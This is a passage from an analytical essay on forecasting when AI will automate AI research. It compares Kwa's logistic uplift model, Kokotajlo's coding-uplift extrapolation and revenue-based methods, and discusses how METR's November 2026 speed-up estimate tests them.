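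If we count from January 2026, the last column gives dates from early 2029 to spring 2034. In the full simulation, the median date for 99% automation is 2032 (Kwa's note gives both mid-2032 and late 2032). That median is a little later than the date in the middle row, probably because compute and staff grow more slowly after 2029.

In most runs, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times today's, and software is at least 1,000 times as efficient. Most of the rise in output comes from compute. With central values, growth in compute multiplies output by more than 100 by 2035, while extra staff and automation together multiply it by about 5. A severe hardware shortage would therefore delay the progress this model forecasts too.

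In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, slower automation (a higher 1/*v*) and faster diminishing returns (a higher *β*) delayed the date most. The split between labour and compute had little effect, because both grow quickly. A *β* of 0.9 moved the median only to 2034, and 1/*v* had to exceed 3.6 to push it into 2036. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down.

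### The hidden value of *r*

Kwa's model has no parameter for the shape of growth, but it does assume a shape. Uplift in the model is 1 / (1 − *f*), so

uplift − 1 = *f* / (1 − *f*) = (*E* / *E*₅₀)^*v*.

Each doubling of "uplift minus one" therefore takes the same amount of effective compute, 0.30/*v* OOMs. This is exponential growth, with *r* equal to exactly 1, but for uplift instead of the time horizon. Kwa says he ruled out superexponential growth to be conservative. He chose a logistic because it is the simplest curve that stays between 0 and 1, and because he expects each unit of progress to automate a constant fraction of the remaining work.

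Raising the logistic's ceiling slightly above 100% can bring back a singularity. In the AI Futures Model, the automation curve levels off at 105% by default, so AI reaches 100% at a finite level of effective compute. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary. The next table applies his uplift formula to ceilings of 100% and 105%, with each step multiplying effective compute by e^(1/*v*).

| Steps above *E*₅₀ | Uplift with a 100% ceiling | Uplift with a 105% ceiling |
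|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0x | 2.1x |
| 1 | 3.7x | 4.3x |
| 2 | 8.4x | 13x |
| 3 | 21x | infinite |

The AI Futures Model avoids infinite uplift by letting automated tasks substitute slightly for the others. But no survey of programmers could distinguish an uplift of 2.0 from one of 2.1, so current data can't show which ceiling is right. Kwa acknowledged a version of this problem when discussing his model. He said the remaining uncertainty was whether the logistic would hold, meaning whether later tasks would be as easy to automate as the early ones.

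His model is still less sensitive to shape than one based on time horizons, because it involves fewer doublings. Raising uplift from 1.6 to 100 takes 7.4 doublings of uplift minus one, while raising an 80% time horizon from 42 minutes to 125 working years takes 18.4 doublings. The table applies different values of *r* to both models and to a forecast by Kokotajlo in which coding uplift rises from 2x to 20x. It gives the total effective compute as a multiple of the amount needed for the first doubling.

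| Measure | *r* of 0.9 | *r* of 1 | *r* of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift, 2x to 20x | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Uplift in Kwa's model, 1.6x to 100x | 5.4 | 7.4 | 10.2 |
| 80% horizon, 42 minutes to 125 working years | 8.6 | 18.4 | 47.8 |

Changing *r* from 0.9 to 1.1 multiplies the requirement by 5.6 for the time horizon, but only by 1.9 for Kwa's measure and 1.4 for coding uplift. Kwa is right that uplift makes the forecast less sensitive to curvature. The improvement comes from choosing a measure that is already closer to its target, and it would remain if he put *r* back into the model.

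### Whether uplift is better evidence

Kwa expected rough estimates of uplift to give much tighter ranges than time horizons would. Lifland doubted this because there was so little evidence about current uplift or its trend. They agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better basis for forecasts by the end of 2026.

Their exchange incidentally showed how fragile the estimates were. Kwa's case against dates in the 2040s relied on the AI Futures Model's uplift of 1.6x, but Lifland told him that the website was out of date and the figure should have been 1.8x. The next table shows how much the difference matters if the log-odds of automation rise by the same amount each year.

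| Uplift at the start of 2025 | 99% automation if uplift a year later was 1.6x | 99% automation if uplift a year later was 1.8x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25x (20% of tasks) | late 2031 | early 2030 |
| 1.43x (30% of tasks) | early 2041 | autumn 2033 |

All four combinations are plausible guesses, yet their dates span 11 years. Much of the uncertainty that came from *r* now comes from *v*, but *v* is easier to measure, at least in principle. Kwa suggests measuring it by repeating uplift studies over time, having older AI systems attempt the jobs people now give to newer ones, and listing what gets automated each year.

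Lifland also thought the model was implausibly confident that 99% automation would come before 2040. Kwa replied that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's output. The range is narrow partly because the model draws its inputs independently, so a simulation rarely combines several slow values. A rough calculation with the slowest values of *v*, *β* and the starting share, and central values for the rest, puts 99% automation in the mid-2040s, a date to which the model gives very little probability. If a single cause, such as a long tail of difficult research tasks, made several inputs slow at once, late dates would be more likely than the simulation implies.

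Testing the model on past data would help, but Kwa doubts this is feasible because AI did so little of the work before 2025. The model also doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill. It therefore forecasts when AI can do nearly all AI research, but not how quickly superintelligence would follow.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) starts with an even simpler model, in which coding uplift minus one has a constant doubling time. The model needs only the present uplift, the doubling time, and the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder.

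Kokotajlo's medians were a starting uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one, and a final uplift of 20x. Uplift minus one must rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, that is 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028.

The estimate of the doubling time is based partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4x with Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later. Uplift minus one therefore rose twelvefold, doubling every two months. Mythos was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend, and correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly in deference to Lifland and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought uplift was growing more slowly.

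The surveys are a weak basis for a trend. The earlier figure is the median answer from 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users, while the later one is a geometric mean from a separate survey. Lifland and colleagues think staff probably overestimate their uplift, but point out that a constant bias wouldn't explain such a large rise. A change in who answered could explain part of the rise.

Estimates of the current uplift vary just as widely. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times faster. METR thought this estimate was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The next table keeps Kokotajlo's doubling time and 20x threshold and changes only the starting uplift.

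| Present uplift | Basis | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | low end of METR's study | spring 2030 |
| 1.2x | high end of METR's study | May 2029 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4x | Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |

The threshold matters less. The full AI Futures Model uses 32x in the median case, which would add about three and a half months to Kokotajlo's date.

If effective compute grows 13x a year, Kwa's values of *v* make uplift minus one double every 5 to 14 months, which puts Kokotajlo's median at the fast end of the range. The comparison is loose because Kwa measures uplift across all AI research as extra staff, while Kokotajlo measures uplift in coding as speed.

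In the full AI Futures Model, the uplift trend is roughly exponential while AI is far from automating all coding, and becomes superexponential as AI gets close because of the 105% ceiling. The forecaster specifies the present uplift and its doubling time, and the model calculates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. This calculation replaces the horizon threshold, but the forecaster still must set how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty. A long tail of very hard tasks would delay full automation even if most tasks were easy.

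A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no speed-up, however large, shows that a company could do without programmers. Under Kwa's formula, a 32x uplift means AI does 97% of the work and people are still essential for the other 3%. The reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a reasonable proxy for how much is left. The reader later suggested that the proxy could be wrong in either direction, because managers might start giving jobs directly to AI before programmers reach 32x, or the best programmers might go far beyond 32x before any manager could do without them.

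### Extrapolating revenue

The revenue method assumes that the leading AI developer's annualized revenue rises exponentially with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the AI Futures Project, revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points. The AI Futures Model treats the index as linear in the logarithm of effective compute. Each OOM of effective compute therefore multiplies revenue by the same factor, so *r* is again 1, this time for revenue.

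Using the index instead of the calendar lets the forecast respond to changes in progress. If a shortage of data centres halves the growth of the index, revenue takes twice as long to grow tenfold. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, the historical relationship implies that revenue grows 10x a year. The forecasters expect growth to slow soon and use a current rate of 5x to 7x a year as their median. At those rates, a hundredfold increase takes 28 to 34 months, compared with 24 months at 10x.

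The method also needs a revenue threshold for the Automated Coder. One suggestion, from a discussion of the AI Futures Project's April update, was to watch for AI coding revenue approaching the combined income of all software engineers. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers. Readers of the August update pointed out that competition could hold revenue down while capability rose, and that generous financing could raise revenue without any gain in capability. Revenue is easy to measure, but it is less closely tied to coding ability than the measures the other two methods use.

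The AI Futures Project gave uplift the most weight in its combined forecast, about half in one version of Kokotajlo's. After adjustments by judgement, the final medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 90th percentile was October 2070, so his forecast was still imprecise after adding methods that depend less on *r*. The three methods agree, but they aren't fully independent, because they share projections of compute and research staff, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters.

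### The November surprise

METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic was an early test of these forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's estimates imply AI was making overall progress 1.7 times faster (roughly 2^0.8, which attributes 80% of a doubling in speed to AI). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

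Kwa's central values fit the new estimate even less well. Software accounts for about 63% of effective compute growth in his model, so making overall progress 1.7 times faster requires software to improve about 2.1 times faster. With his central *α* of 0.21, that requires an uplift of about 35x, so AI would have to do 97% of the work. Even with *α* at the top of his range, the uplift must be 8.5x, with AI doing 88% of the work. In January, Kwa had put the share at 25% to 50%. Either AI help raises research output far more than he assumed, automation advanced very quickly in 2026, or METR's estimate is too high.

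Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic producing the estimate, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), but Anthropic's redactions make it hard to check. Earlier informed guesses also differed. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, whereas Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5x six weeks before METR's report.

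In response, Lifland and colleagues tried several simple extrapolations to a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The table shows the shape each method assumes.

| What the method extends | Assumed shape | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| AI's research taste | straight line at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
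| Labour uplift reported by staff | exponential | mid-2028 |
| Uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | faster than exponential | July or December 2027 |

The last method assumes that each index point multiplies uplift by a larger factor than the one before, and that this factor rises linearly. The result is close to titotal's quadratic curve, with uplift in place of the time horizon and the index in place of time. The forecasters inferred the rising factor from the recent acceleration, which might instead be a single change of slope. Replacing the exponential with this curve brings the date forward by six months to a year.
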